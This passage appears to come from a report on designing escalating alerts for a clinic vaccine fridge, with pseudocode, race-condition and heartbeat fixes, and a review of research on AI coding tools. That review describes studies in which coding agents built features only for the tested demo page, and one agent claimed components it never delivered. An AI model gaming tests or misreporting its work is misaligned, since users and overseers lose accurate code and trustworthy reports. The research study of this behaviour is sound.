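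GoAlert, an open-source on-call program, takes a similar approach. pkg.go.dev's *engine* (2024) describes a database-backed loop that handles the escalation of unacknowledged alerts, and pkg.go.dev's *escalationmanager* (2024) documents a separate module that updates the state of all active escalation policies. pkg.go.dev's *escalation* (2020) lists some of what the program tracks for each alert, including the step number, the time of the last escalation and the number of times the chain has looped. Adding the timeout to the time of the last escalation gives the deadline, so that field serves the same purpose as a next-action time.

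### When the text fails

Suppose the messaging company has an outage from 02:09 to 02:11. Line 8 raises an error, line 11 logs it, and line 13 sets the flag anyway. Texting works again by 02:11, but the program never retries, so nobody gets a message all weekend.

ARGUS similarly reports a failing channel and skips it because, as Benslama puts it, "alerting must never break the analysis". That is a good reason not to crash, but for an urgent alert the program also needs to count the failure as "no answer" and move on to the next step. A failed text is more helpful than an unanswered one because the program can try something else at once instead of waiting five minutes.

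Moving to the next person immediately after each failure can also lose the alert. Twilio lists account suspensions among the reasons messages fail, and a suspension would block the texts to all three people. A chain with a cap on repeats could then use up every attempt within seconds, before 02:11. Twilio also charges for most failed messages, so rapid retries cost money. It is better to try a second channel for the same person first, such as an automated call through a different company, as the Doberman software does in Freiburg. If that fails too, the program can wait a minute before trying the next person, and it should keep trying for as long as the fridge is warm.

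### The ticket

Line 12 has no error handling, so if the ticket system is down, the error stops the function before line 13 sets the flag. The manager then gets a text every minute until the system recovers. That would be about 230 texts by 06:00, and the manager would probably be more likely to wake up than if the program had worked correctly.

When the ticket system is up, line 12 opens a ticket and the program never checks it again. This matters most if the fridge recovers by itself. If the fault is a power cut and the electricity comes back at 09:00 on Saturday, the fridge cools down, line 15 resets the flag, and staff find a cold fridge on Monday. The ticket is then the only prominent sign that the vaccine spent several hours above 8°C. If no one opens the list, staff may give injections from that stock, as they did in San Diego.

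The remedy is a *sweep*, a scheduled search for open tickets that nobody has touched for too long. Each ticket it finds becomes an alert with its own escalation chain. How long a ticket may go untouched depends on what it is for. Once the fridge is cold again, checking the stock can wait until Monday, as long as it happens before the first injection, so a sweep at 07:30 on working days would be early enough. The sweep should count only updates made by people, because otherwise it would miss neglected tickets that have recent automatic comments from the monitoring program.

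### An acknowledgment at 02:15

Once the program has both a worker and a way to acknowledge, the two can collide. Suppose the manager replies "OK" at the moment the five minutes run out:

1. The worker reads the alert and finds that it is overdue at level 1.
2. The code that handles replies records the manager's acknowledgment.
3. The worker, still using what it read in step 1, writes "notified at level 2" over the acknowledgment.

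The deputy gets a text and, ten minutes later, so does the director, although the manager is already driving to the clinic. Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. It is hard to catch in testing because the two operations have to happen within a fraction of a second of each other.

A *conditional update* prevents it. Each alert carries a version number, which rises by one whenever its state or level changes. The worker asks the database to make its change only if the version is the one it read:

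```
UPDATE alerts
SET level = 2, next_action = '02:25', version = 8
WHERE id = 17 AND version = 7;
```

The database applies changes to the same record one at a time and reports how many records each command changed. If the acknowledgment runs first, the version is already 8, so the worker's command changes no records and the worker sends no text. If the worker's command runs first, it changes one record and the worker texts the deputy. The manager's acknowledgment then still succeeds, because it requires only that the alert is still waiting for an answer, and the chain stops before it reaches the director. The deputy may have been woken unnecessarily, but a second text could explain that the manager has taken over.

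This condition also lets the clinic run two copies of the worker on different computers in case one breaks down. If both find the same overdue alert, only one update succeeds. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, GoAlert's loop has a similar guarantee that it makes only one attempt per contact method at a time, no matter how many copies are running.

### Events that arrive twice

Networks sometimes lose replies, so if the program asks the messaging company to send a text and gets no reply, the text may or may not have gone out. The program can try again and risk sending a duplicate, or give up and risk sending nothing. For a warm fridge, a duplicate is clearly better than no text. Other systems also retry when they send information to the program and get no reply, so the program has to handle receiving the same event more than once.

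*REGAL* (Agrawal, 2026) describes a design that supplies AI agents with a company's engineering data and sends alerts when the data change. Its stream of changes guarantees *at-least-once delivery*, which means that it repeats an update if necessary and may deliver it twice. The alert handling is *idempotent*, so processing the same update again doesn't change the final state. These two rules are meant to keep a restart from missing a change or sending a duplicate notification. The published description includes no acknowledgment timeout, so the rules protect the first notification but don't specify what happens if nobody answers it.

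Whether an instruction is idempotent often depends on how the programmer words it. If the code runs "add one to the level" twice, the alert goes from the manager straight to the director and skips the deputy. Running "change version 7 to version 8" a second time has no effect, so the conditional update is already idempotent.

A duplicate acknowledgment can wrongly stop the chain. Suppose the manager replies "OK" at 02:14 and falls asleep again. An hour later, the fridge is still warm, so the program restarts the chain. The messaging company then delivers the 02:14 reply again because it never received confirmation of the first delivery. The program treats it as a new acknowledgment and stops the chain for another hour. To prevent this, the program can store the identifier of every incoming reply and ignore any reply it has seen before.

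A similar check on outgoing messages can have the opposite problem. If it allows only one message per alert, it recreates the flag from line 13. It should allow one message per *version* of each alert, which stops accidental copies and lets reminders through.

The fridge code can also send duplicate texts when the network is working. Line 15 resets the flag at exactly 8°C, so a fridge that hovers around that temperature triggers a new text each time it rises above 8°C. REGAL avoids this with *hysteresis*, where an alert ends only once the measurement is back past the limit by a safety margin. For the fridge, the margin might be one degree.

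### If the program stops running

None of these repairs works if the program has stopped. A crashed program can't report its own crash, so to anyone waiting for alerts, the crash looks the same as a period with nothing to report.

The remedy is a *heartbeat*, a regular signal to an outside service, much like Doberman's updates to a remote computer. Prometheus users can create one with an alert that is always active. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* gives the rule, whose condition is a constant and so can never become false. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* page explains that if this alert stops firing, an external system should report that the alerting has failed. The page lists bad credentials and firewalls among the likely causes, neither of which would stop the monitoring program itself.

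The heartbeat has to come from the part of the program that does the work. If a separate loop sends it, it can continue for days while the worker is stuck. The heartbeat should also depend on a recent sensor reading. In the original function, a broken sensor makes line 5 fail every minute without ever triggering an alert. At the hospital in Mendocino, a heartbeat tied to fresh readings might have alerted staff to the broken freezer hours earlier, if the fault had interrupted the readings.

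How long the outside service should wait is a matter of judgment. For jobs that run at intervals, Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends allowing time for at least two full runs. A job that runs every four hours and takes an hour would get about ten hours. By that rule, the service could raise the alarm after little more than two minutes for a check that runs every minute. A clinic doesn't need to be that strict, and waiting 15 minutes would avoid false alarms from a brief internet fault.

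A heartbeat sent over the internet doesn't prove that texts are getting through. The Prometheus guide recommends testing the whole path, from the first component to the final email, over checking each part separately. The clinic could do this with a test alert every Monday morning that the manager has to acknowledge. The heartbeat service should notify more than one person when the signal stops, or its message could go unanswered like the first alert.

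### A repaired version

The pseudocode below combines the repairs. It keeps the clinic's three-level chain and timeouts, except that once the alert is more than 90 minutes old, the last wait becomes 45 minutes, so a full pass then takes an hour.

```
every 60 seconds:                                    # detector
    temp = read_sensor(); save the time of this reading
    if temp > 8 and the fridge has no open alert:
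        create alert(state="notified", level=0, next_action=now, version=1)
    if temp has been below 7 for 15 minutes:
        set the fridge's open alert to "resolved"; version += 1
    for each fridge alert without a ticket: open one under the alert's id

every 10 seconds:                                    # escalation worker
    for each unresolved alert a with next_action <= now:
        n = 1 if a.state == "acknowledged" or a.level == 3, else a.level + 1
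        in one transaction:
            update a: state="notified", level=n, version=a.version + 1,
                      next_action=now + wait(n, age of a)
                only if its version is still a.version
            if that changed a record: add message(a, a.version + 1, person[n]) to outbox
    if the last reading is under 5 minutes old
            and no message has waited over 5 minutes: send heartbeat

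every 10 seconds:                                    # sender
    for each waiting message m in outbox:
        if m's alert is acknowledged or resolved: cancel m
        else if a text or, failing that, a call goes through: mark m "handed over"
        else: failed(m)

when a provider reports m as failed or undelivered: failed(m)

failed(m):
    mark m "failed"
    bring the alert's next_action forward to now + 1 minute
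        only if its state is "notified" and its version is still m.version

when person P replies "OK" in message r:
    if r is new, in one transaction:
        save r's id
        update the alert: state="acknowledged", owner=P, version += 1,
                          next_action=now + 60 minutes
            only if its state is "notified"

every working day at 07:30:                          # ticket sweep
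    for each open ticket that no person has touched, without an open alert:
        create alert(state="notified", level=0, next_action=now, version=1)
when a person updates a ticket: resolve the ticket's own alert
```

A *transaction* is a group of database changes that either all happen or all fail. Without one, a crash could leave the alert at the deputy's level with no message for the deputy in the *outbox*, the list of messages waiting to go out. The sender can still produce a duplicate if it crashes after handing over a text but before marking it as sent, but it can't lose a message in the outbox.

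On the clinic's Saturday, the manager gets a text at 02:10, the computer goes down for a restart at 02:12, and the deputy gets a text when the program comes back at 02:20. If the deputy replies "OK" at 02:26, the texts stop, but the alert has a next-action time of 03:26. If the fridge is still warm then, the chain begins again with the manager. If the computer never comes back, the heartbeat service detects this at about 02:27 and notifies someone directly.

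The repaired version is about three times as long as the original and needs a database, a second messaging company and an outside heartbeat service. A small clinic may have nobody to maintain all that. The clinic could keep the sensor check, the ticket and the heartbeat, and pass the alert to a commercial on-call product, but somebody would still have to enter a second contact.

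## Do AI coding tools leave out the follow-up, and how strong is the evidence?

Nobody knows how often AI coding tools leave out the follow-up. At least among research preprints, there seems to be no experiment in which an AI model writes alerting code and researchers then test what the code does when nobody answers. The alert-once function in the previous section is a made-up example, and ARGUS is a single program whose developer knew what it lacked, so neither is much evidence about coding assistants in general.

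Researchers have measured how AI models handle timed behaviour, incomplete tests and unstated requirements other than follow-up. Their results make it plausible that AI coding tools leave out the follow-up. The results are also relevant to four proposed causes, but nobody has tested any of the four on alerts.

| Proposed cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The request names an event and a recipient but not what to do if nobody answers | Measured on other tasks: models miss requirements that the prompt leaves unsaid |
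| Follow-up needs stored state and a clock outside the function that sends the message | Weak: failures in one computer game, and one missing database column |
| A visible test for "message sent" passes without any follow-up | Measured on other tasks: agents drop things that the tests don't check |
| Tutorials for messaging services usually show a single call that sends one message | Conjecture |

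### Requirements that the request never mentions

The clinic's request says to text a manager when the fridge is warm, but doesn't mention that the manager might be asleep. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, studied how models handle gaps of this kind. They gave 341 programming tasks from two benchmarks (standard sets of problems with tests) to three models that write out their reasoning before they answer: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of the 1,023 resulting programs, 813 failed their tests. Experienced programmers and students then read the reasoning behind the failures and classified what had gone wrong.

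They traced 53.6 percent of the problems to prompts that lacked context or described the task unclearly, and 40.1 percent to the model's reasoning. Of the reasoning problems, 59.7 percent were failures to grasp implicit requirements, a category made up of neglected boundary cases and missing error handling. That is about 24 percent of all the problems (0.401 × 0.597). Failing to handle a manager who never replies is a similar mistake, because the program works as long as everything goes normally.

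The fridge request might not fall in that category, though. Unclear descriptions in the prompt account for another 24 percent of the problems (0.536 × 0.444), and an annotator could reasonably put the missing follow-up there and blame the clinic. The category's boundary is also unclear. The paper's example of an implicit requirement is a program that fails to create a missing folder, but the prompt for that task said to "create any containing directories as needed". If the annotators classified other stated requirements as implicit, 59.7 percent is too high.

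The three models date from December 2024 and January 2025, and the best of them solved only 30 percent of the problems in one benchmark and 6 percent in the other. The failure rates are therefore little evidence of how often current models fail, though current models may still make the same kinds of mistakes.

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They started with 4,487 attempts at programming tasks that had passed every test in their benchmark. For each attempt, an AI agent listed what the prompt required, wrote new tests for anything the attempt might have missed, and kept only those the benchmark's reference solution passed. A second agent removed tests of behaviour the prompt didn't require. In the end, 1,545 of the original attempts (34.4 percent) failed at least one remaining test.

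AI agents made these judgments, but each comes with a test that others can rerun. The share ranged from 7.6 percent on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified to 53.6 percent on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 passing attempts. It was 43.5 percent on DeepSWE, which supplied most of the attempts. The overall figure of 34.4 percent includes both stated and unstated requirements, so it doesn't measure how often models miss requirements that nobody told them about.

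To decide who is to blame for a missed requirement, Yao and colleagues use a rule with three outcomes:

- *Explicit*: the auditing agent can quote a clause of the prompt that states the requirement. An attempt that misses it is wrong, however many models make the same mistake.
- *Necessary but implicit*: the prompt doesn't state the requirement, but no more than half of the models skip it. An attempt that misses it is still wrong, because most models worked it out.
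- *Ambiguous*: the prompt doesn't state the requirement, and more than half of the models skip it. The prompt is at fault and the attempt is not.

A model "skips" a requirement if most of its passing attempts at the task fail the test for that requirement. Suppose six models each write the fridge program five times. A model skips the follow-up if at least three of its five programs alert only once. If two of the six models skip it, every program that alerts only once counts as defective, but if four skip it, none does, and the clinic's request is considered at fault instead.

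The same program can therefore be marked wrong or excused depending on what other models do, and the count leaves out an omission that nearly all models share. This is a reasonable way to score models fairly in a benchmark, since the author should probably have spelled out a requirement that most capable readers miss. It is less useful to a clinic that wants to know whether someone will respond to a fridge alert.

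Yao and colleagues point out that an agent may recognise an implicit requirement and skip it anyway, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour, or because the agent's standing instructions are to keep changes minimal. In that case, a clearer understanding of the fridge problem would not help, because the model would already have the relevant knowledge but no incentive to use it.

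The method can also miss a missing follow-up because it keeps a new test only if the reference solution passes. If the reference solution also alerts only once, it would fail a test in which the manager never responds, and the auditing agent would discard that test. Yao and colleagues assume that the reference does everything the prompt requires, and they set aside cases where it doesn't.

One DeepSWE task is to implement alert rules in Updo, a monitoring program, so that a target counts as down after a set number of failed checks and as recovered after a set number of successful ones. All seven audited attempts passed the official tests but failed a new one, because they reported a count of two after the second successful check, when the reference solution had already reset the count to zero. The prompt didn't specify which was right, and Yao and colleagues classed the requirement as ambiguous,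 as they did with at least one requirement in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the task doesn't cover whether anybody responds to an alert, so the closest thing to a test of AI-written alerting code doesn't show whether AI tools leave out the follow-up.

### Memory and a clock

Follow-up needs a stored deadline and a worker to check it, as in the repaired version. Perhaps models leave these out because they are harder to build than a single function that sends a text, or because they don't fit in the piece of code the models are writing.

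The most relevant result comes from *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote several small computer games from lists of requirements. Even when the requirements had no "smells" (signs of poor wording, such as vagueness), both models consistently failed some of the requirements for *Snake*, including behaviour tied to timed events. Each model had the same pass rate in all five of its runs, so poor wording and chance are both unlikely explanations for the failures.

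But *Arkanoid*, a brick-breaking game, also depends on a clock, and both models handled it better than any other game. DeepSeek-V3 met all 19 requirements in three of its five runs. Timing alone doesn't seem to make these models fail. A game's clock only has to run while somebody is playing, so none of the games would test whether a clock survives a restart, as the clinic's must at 02:12.

Some of the recurring failures involved several requirements for the same function. In a dice game, for instance, the models sometimes implemented only some of the related rules for scoring and ending the game. An alerting program has similarly connected requirements, because sending, waiting, acknowledging and resolving all change the same record.

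One of the attempts that Yao and colleagues audited left out storage. The task was to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of the image files for each album, and the prompt explicitly required a new database column for them. GPT-5.6 wrote the code that finds the images and added the matching field to the program, but it never created the column. The attempt passed anyway, because the only new check in the official test was whether the program found an image called "cover.jpg". The clinic's program has the same problem, because its code acts but doesn't store the record it needs. Yao and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it can't show that models omit storage more often than they omit anything else.

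Putting the follow-up in the design may not be enough to make it work. In *RealBench*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave six models written requirements for 61 Python projects and diagrams of the parts each project should have. The highest average scores among the six were 91 percent for producing the parts, 45 percent for producing parts that ran, and 19 percent for passing the tests. They conclude that models are good at creating the parts in a diagram but often fill them with grammar and logic errors. If the clinic had drawn a box labelled "escalation", it would probably have received a piece of code with that name, and a reviewer who looked only for the name would have missed any errors in the code.

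These numbers are probably too pessimistic for 2026. The newest of the six models came out in May 2025, and each had one attempt at a project without being able to run the code and correct it, whereas coding agents now do both. But the pattern recurs in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026), where most failures came after the program was already running. For every model in that comparison, the main problems were behaviour that didn't match the requirements and runtime problems such as crashes and hangs. If a clinic tests its new program and sees a text arrive, it knows the program runs, but most of the failures in that comparison happened after that point.

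People who don't program may instead ask a model for a *workflow*, a chain of automated steps usually shown as a diagram. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a model left out a rule about 12.6 times per 100 prompts when it wrote the whole workflow in one step, and 5.7 times when the job was split into stages. These counts come from a keyword search of an AI judge's comments, so they are reliable only for broad trends. Ordering mistakes were far more common than missing rules.

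Two features of that experiment limit how far its results apply to the fridge. A "DAG" is a diagram without loops, so it could hold the manager, the deputy and the director in sequence but could not by itself send the alert through that sequence again. The models also answered without reasoning first, which may have affected the results. In *Chat2Workflow* (2026), a comparison of 15 models on a similar job, the reasoning version of Kimi-K2 beat the ordinary version in every type of task.

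### Agents that deliver what the tests check

A visible test that checks only for one text and one ticket gives a coding agent no reason to add follow-up, because the program passes without it.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examines how agents behave when they can run the tests used to score their work. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, ran GitHub's Copilot command-line agent once with Claude Opus 4.7 and once with GPT-5.5. They instructed it to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library that other programmers could use in their own applications. They scored the result with 222 tests of the table's behavior and separately checked whether selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation really ran from the library.

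In 6 of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests, and they delivered real libraries with 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours missing or wrong. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222.

Despite the near-perfect scores, in 7 of the 12 runs at least one of the four functions worked only on the demonstration page that the tests used, while the library's version was unused or didn't exist. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling library code. In one GPT-5.5 run with a perfect score, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing function. In another run, the agent produced a single 1,758-line file with no library but reported that it had built the components.

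If access to the tests made no difference, there would be about a 2.5 percent chance that all seven of these runs were among the 12 with access. This is decent evidence from a small sample, but it covers only two agents and one task. The agents also responded differently to an instruction, given in six of the 12 runs, to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal. All three Claude runs with this instruction kept the library intact, but two of the three GPT-5.5 runs did not. In the third, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests and delivered a working library that scored 161.

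Ma and colleagues explicitly asked for the library, and the agents still neglected it once the tests defined what counted as finished. Nobody asked for the follow-up in the clinic's case, so the clinic has even less protection. The comparison is not exact, because the agents in the experiment wrote most of the behaviour but put it in the wrong place, whereas alert-once code lacks the behaviour altogether.

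Yao and colleagues describe an attempt that comes closer. In a task for the Open Library website, the program had to move readers' notes from one book record to another and report how many it could not move. GPT-5.6 wrote code that reported 1 whenever there was any conflict, so it would give the wrong count for a user with five conflicting notes. The attempt still passed the official test, which contained exactly one note that could not move. Yao and colleagues make no claim about intent, and the prompt's wording about "one failure" may have contributed.

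The clinic's situation is most like that of the six runs without access, since a clinic that sends a one-line request doesn't supply tests. In those runs the agents wrote their own tests, which didn't cover the interactive behaviour that was missing, so the clinic isn't better off without a visible test. One agent considered testing in a real browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". An assistant that writes its own test for the fridge program would most likely check that the text goes out, because that is what the clinic asked for. The test also needs to cover the case where the manager doesn't reply, whoever writes it.

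### Examples that stop at "send"

Models learn to program from existing code, and a beginner's guide to a texting service can reasonably stop after sending the first message. If most alerting examples in a model's training data stop there, its own programs may too. This is the weakest of the four explanations, because nobody seems to have published a count of what tutorials contain or a way to connect that count with what models write.

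A related count comes from *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), which analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, an open-source platform for building workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. Every template includes at least one AI component, such as a model that sorts incoming email. The study used the files that describe each workflow, so it shows how the workflows were built but not what happened when they ran.

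Tang and colleagues found some form of the platform's error handling in 1,829 of the templates, or 30 percent. Most of it was settings on a single step, such as continuing after an error or retrying. Only 100 of the 5,383 instances of error handling were triggers for a separate error workflow. In 684 templates, 11 percent of the total, they could link the error handling to the output of an AI model.

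These settings don't provide the follow-up that the fridge alert needs. The setting that continues after an error does roughly what lines 10 and 11 of the clinic's function do when a text fails, and that function still loses the alert. A text that the manager sleeps through produces no error, so a template could use every one of these settings and still not detect the missed alert.

Tang and colleagues also looked for *human gates*, points where a person has to approve something before the workflow acts on the outside world. They detected gates in 167 templates (2.78 percent). In 1,592 others, the AI model's output could reach an outside service, for example as an email, without a person or checking step in between. The detection rule may have missed some gates because it required an approval step or a phrase such as "wait for approval", and it followed each path for no more than six steps.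 However, it counted a whole template as gated even if only one path had a gate.

An approval gate differs from an acknowledgment timeout because silence has nearly opposite effects in the two cases. If nobody answers a request to approve a social media post, the post stays unpublished and little harm follows, but the vaccine warms up if nobody answers the fridge alert. Leaving the time limit off a gate is therefore easier to justify than leaving it off an alert.

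One template, "Production AI Playbook: Human Oversight", does include a time limit. An AI model improves a submitted text, and the workflow asks for approval through Slack or email. The workflow publishes the text if it is approved, has a separate branch for rejections, and passes the request to a manager if it times out. The same design for a fridge alert would be a two-level escalation chain. Tang and colleagues describe no further step if the manager doesn't respond either.

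They recommend that designers plan for a lack of response as well as for approval and rejection. Their other case study, a template that reads invoices, suggests why. When the template can't tell whether an invoice is new, it sends a Slack message and waits for a person to mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it. They mention no time limit. If the reviewer were on holiday, the invoice would presumably wait until the reviewer came back, much like the clinic's ticket.

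A template with "Human Oversight" in its name exists to teach oversight, so it is weak evidence of ordinary practice. The other 6,002 templates also have limits as evidence. They are public, so demonstrations and tutorials are overrepresented compared with the workflows that companies rely on, and all of them contain AI steps, which a simple fridge alarm would not. Most importantly, nobody knows how many of them an AI model wrote. If people built most of them, they show what human authors leave out. That would fit the conjecture about examples, since the training data of a model trained on such templates would rarely include a branch for when nobody responds. It would also fit a more ordinary explanation, that people and models both write mainly for the case where everything works.

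### How to measure the omission directly

A small experiment could replace much of this inference by giving several coding assistants the same alerting requests in two versions. For the clinic, the plain version is the original sentence about texting the manager and opening a ticket. The urgent version adds, "The vaccine is ruined after 12 hours, and the building is empty at weekends." Neither version mentions reminders, deadlines or a second person.

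Each assistant would work in a folder that contains a simulated texting service, a simulated ticket system and a staff list with phone numbers for the manager, the deputy and the director. With only the manager's number, an assistant could not write code that reaches anybody else, and its program would be marked down for a gap in the information. The texting service must accept replies, and its instructions must explain how a program reads them.

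Hidden tests on a simulated clock would score each program only on which messages it sends and when, so it could use a database, a timer or some method the researchers didn't think of. Four tests would separate the main kinds of program. The table shows the expected results for versions of the code in the previous section.

| Hidden test | Original function | No flag, so a text every minute | Timer in memory, flag saved to a file | Repaired version |
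|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers: does anyone get a second message? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody answers: does anyone besides the manager get a message? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The manager replies at minute 3: do the messages stop for the next half hour? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The computer restarts at minute 2 and nobody answers: does the deputy get a message? | No | No | No | Yes |

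The original function passes the test in which the manager replies only because it never sends a second message, so passing that test is meaningful only if the program also contacts a second person when nobody answers. A program that texts the whole staff list at once would do well on the tests in which the manager stays silent, even though it has no acknowledgment timeout. The researchers should therefore record when messages are sent as well as how many.

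Some assistants will ask a question before they write anything. The researchers should record a question like "What should happen if the manager doesn't reply?" in its own column of the results rather than count it as an omission. They could answer every question with the same neutral sentence, such as "Use your judgment," so that the run can continue.

Comparing the two versions of the request tests whether assistants leave out the follow-up because the request gives no reason to include it. If 20 percent of the programs contact a second person in the plain version and 40 percent do so in the urgent one, the assistants could already write the follow-up but were more likely to omit it without a stated reason. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, the researchers would need about 82 programs per version from each assistant. Using 82 different requests, about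 greenhouses, server rooms and failed payments, would be better than repeating the fridge request 82 times, because repeats would mostly show how the assistant responds to that one request.

The same set-up could test the other explanations. Half of the runs could include a visible test that checks only for one text and one ticket. If those programs follow up less often, visible tests are part of the cause. A small extra group of requests could spell out the whole chain, naming each person to contact and how many minutes to wait. Failures on these requests would point to difficulty with memory and clocks, since the assistant would no longer have to think of the follow-up. To test the effect of examples, researchers could vary the sample code in the texting service's instructions, so that it sends one message in half of the runs and sends a message and waits for a reply in the other half.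 That would measure only the effect of an example given to the model, not of the thousands it may have seen in training.

A fair test would need two comparisons. It should include some requests where follow-up would be a nuisance, such as a text saying that the weekly report is ready. Otherwise, an assistant that adds an escalation chain to everything would get a perfect score without judging when people need one. Some human programmers should also get the same requests, in the same folder, with the same information. If they leave out the follow-up as often as the assistants do, the problem is the one-line requests rather than anything specific to AI.

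## What happens at night, or when nobody is on shift?

Even a program that passes all four hidden tests can let the vaccine spoil, because the tests check who gets a message but not whether that person can answer it. At 02:10 on a Saturday, the manager may be off shift, on call but asleep, or using a phone that silences texts overnight. The clinic's schedule may also name nobody. If the code alerts only once, the alert can go unanswered in any of these situations. A chain works better in some of them than in others.

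| Situation at 02:10 | Alert-once code | Escalation chain | Rule needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager is on call but asleep | Texts the manager once | Tries the deputy at 02:15, who may be asleep too | Use a louder channel, and keep trying into the morning |
| The phone suppresses the notification | Texts the manager once and logs "text sent" | Moves on at 02:15 because nobody has acknowledged | Let the alerting number ring through, and test it |
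| The manager is off shift | Texts the manager anyway | Wastes a level if it stores names instead of shifts | Look up who is on duty each time a message goes out |
| The schedule names nobody | Texts its one fixed number, or nobody if it reads the schedule | Skips every level and may end at once | Keep a contact outside the schedule, and record that nobody was on duty |

### Asleep, or beside a silent phone

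With answer rates of 70, 80 and 90 percent, the clinic's three-level chain fails six times in 1,000. At night the rates are probably much lower. If the manager answers 40 percent of the time, the deputy 50 percent and the director 60 percent, the chance that nobody answers is 12 percent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), 20 times as high.

A second pass at 02:40 would cut the failure rate from 12 percent to 1.4 percent (0.12 × 0.12) only if the second attempt were independent of the first. A manager who slept through the first text, or left the phone in the kitchen, will probably miss the next one too. If everyone who misses the first message also misses the second, the failure rate stays at 12 percent.

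Suppose instead that half of each person's failures to respond have a cause that lasts all night, and the other half are due to chance on that attempt. On 30 percent of nights, the manager won't respond to any message. On the other nights, each attempt fails with a probability of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The chance that the manager misses both messages is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43², which is also about 0.43. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the deputy and 0.25 for the director, so two passes fail about 3.6 percent of the time. Each further pass helps less, and the overnight failure rate can't fall below 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 1.5 percent.

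The repaired program makes a pass every hour, and most people would be awake for the one at 08:40. If the higher answer rates apply by then, and if missing the night alerts doesn't make a person more likely to miss the morning one, that pass cuts the 12 percent to less than 0.1 percent, with five and a half hours of the Moderna limit left. The true figure is higher, because someone who has lost their phone won't answer in the morning either. For a fridge, the 08:40 pass still probably does more good than a second quick pass at 02:40, but it comes too late for a server that has to be running again within minutes.

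A second attempt at night is more useful if it uses a different channel, such as a phone call instead of a text. A call may also get through when the phone silences notifications overnight. Many phones let their owner exempt chosen numbers from the night setting, and some let a call through if the same number rings twice within a few minutes. The repeat-call feature doesn't help if the calling service uses a different number each time. Before a first night on call, the manager could switch the phone to its night setting and see whether a test call rings.

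### An alarm that nobody can silence from bed

Shipping has a standard for the case where the person on duty may be asleep. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) for alarms that check whether the officer on watch is still alert. The officer has to press a reset button, or do something else on the bridge that the system registers, before an interval of 3 to 12 minutes runs out. Otherwise a light flashes on the bridge, and the alarm then escalates:

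- After 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge.
- After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds wherever the backup officer or the master is.
- After another 90 seconds, an alarm sounds for other crew members who can take action.

If the interval is 12 minutes and the officer falls asleep just after a reset, the last alarm sounds 14 minutes later. On larger ships, the final wait can be three minutes instead of 90 seconds, to give the backup officer time to reach the bridge. On non-passenger ships, the alarms away from the bridge may all sound at once. They must be loud enough to wake people.

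The crew can reset the alarm only from places on the bridge that allow a proper lookout. A master who wakes up in a cabin has to go there to stop the noise, whereas the clinic's manager can text "OK" and go back to sleep. IMO also requires that holding the button down not extend the interval, so nobody can defeat the alarm by wedging the button. The clinic's equivalent would be a button beside the fridge, which would prove that somebody had arrived, but the texts would have to pause while that person was driving in.

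The standard also included an automatic mode, in which the alarm ran only while the ship's heading or track control was on. According to Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, IMO later advised ships not to use this mode because it was not usable on a ship that complied with the main international convention on safety at sea. An alarm that runs only while another system is on leaves a gap in coverage whenever that system is off.

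### Looking up the recipient when the message goes out

The original fridge function hard-codes the manager's number, so it texts the manager during holidays and after the manager has left the job. The repaired version's list of three people is better, but it is also fixed. An alert that lasts from Saturday morning to Monday spans several shifts. If the program stored the names at 02:10, it would still be texting Friday night's deputy on Sunday.

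The program should therefore store the escalation steps but look up who is on call each time it needs to notify someone. PagerDuty fixes the steps when an incident triggers, but it checks who is on call then and again whenever it assigns or escalates the incident to a schedule. *Escalation policies*, a page in the documentation for GitLab, a platform for storing and running code, similarly describes notifying whoever is on call when a rule takes effect.

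The repaired version needs one more change, because its worker writes a person's name into the outbox and the sender may not send the message until later. If texting is down from 07:55 to 08:05 and shifts change at 08:00, a text queued before 08:00 goes to somebody who has just gone home. The worker should write "whoever is on duty at level 2" instead, and the sender should look up the number when it sends the message.

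The monitoring program at a Stanford University physics laboratory checks who is on duty about every five minutes. *A flexible test facility for liquid xenon detector development* (Angelico, Dalmasson and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory's equipment, which holds up to about 60 kg of xenon at roughly −110°C for weeks at a time, with as few as two people to run it. The program reads a file of operators' phone numbers and shift times, and phones the person on duty if they were not on duty at the previous check. It then compares the latest temperatures and pressures with their limits. If one is out of range, it emails the operator and keeps phoning until the problem is resolved.

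The call at the start of a shift also tests whether the operator can be reached, so the laboratory can find out that a phone is off or a number is wrong before anything breaks. As with Doberman, a second program off site raises the alarm if the laboratory's own computer stops responding.

Angelico and colleagues write that the code is designed so that there is always a designated operator for it to phone. They don't explain what it does if the file has a gap or the operator sleeps through the calls. The file also names a run coordinator, but they describe no timeout after which the program phones that person. They also give no alarm counts or response times, so the design is a good example of how to look up the recipient, but it doesn't show that operators answer.

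### 01:30, twice

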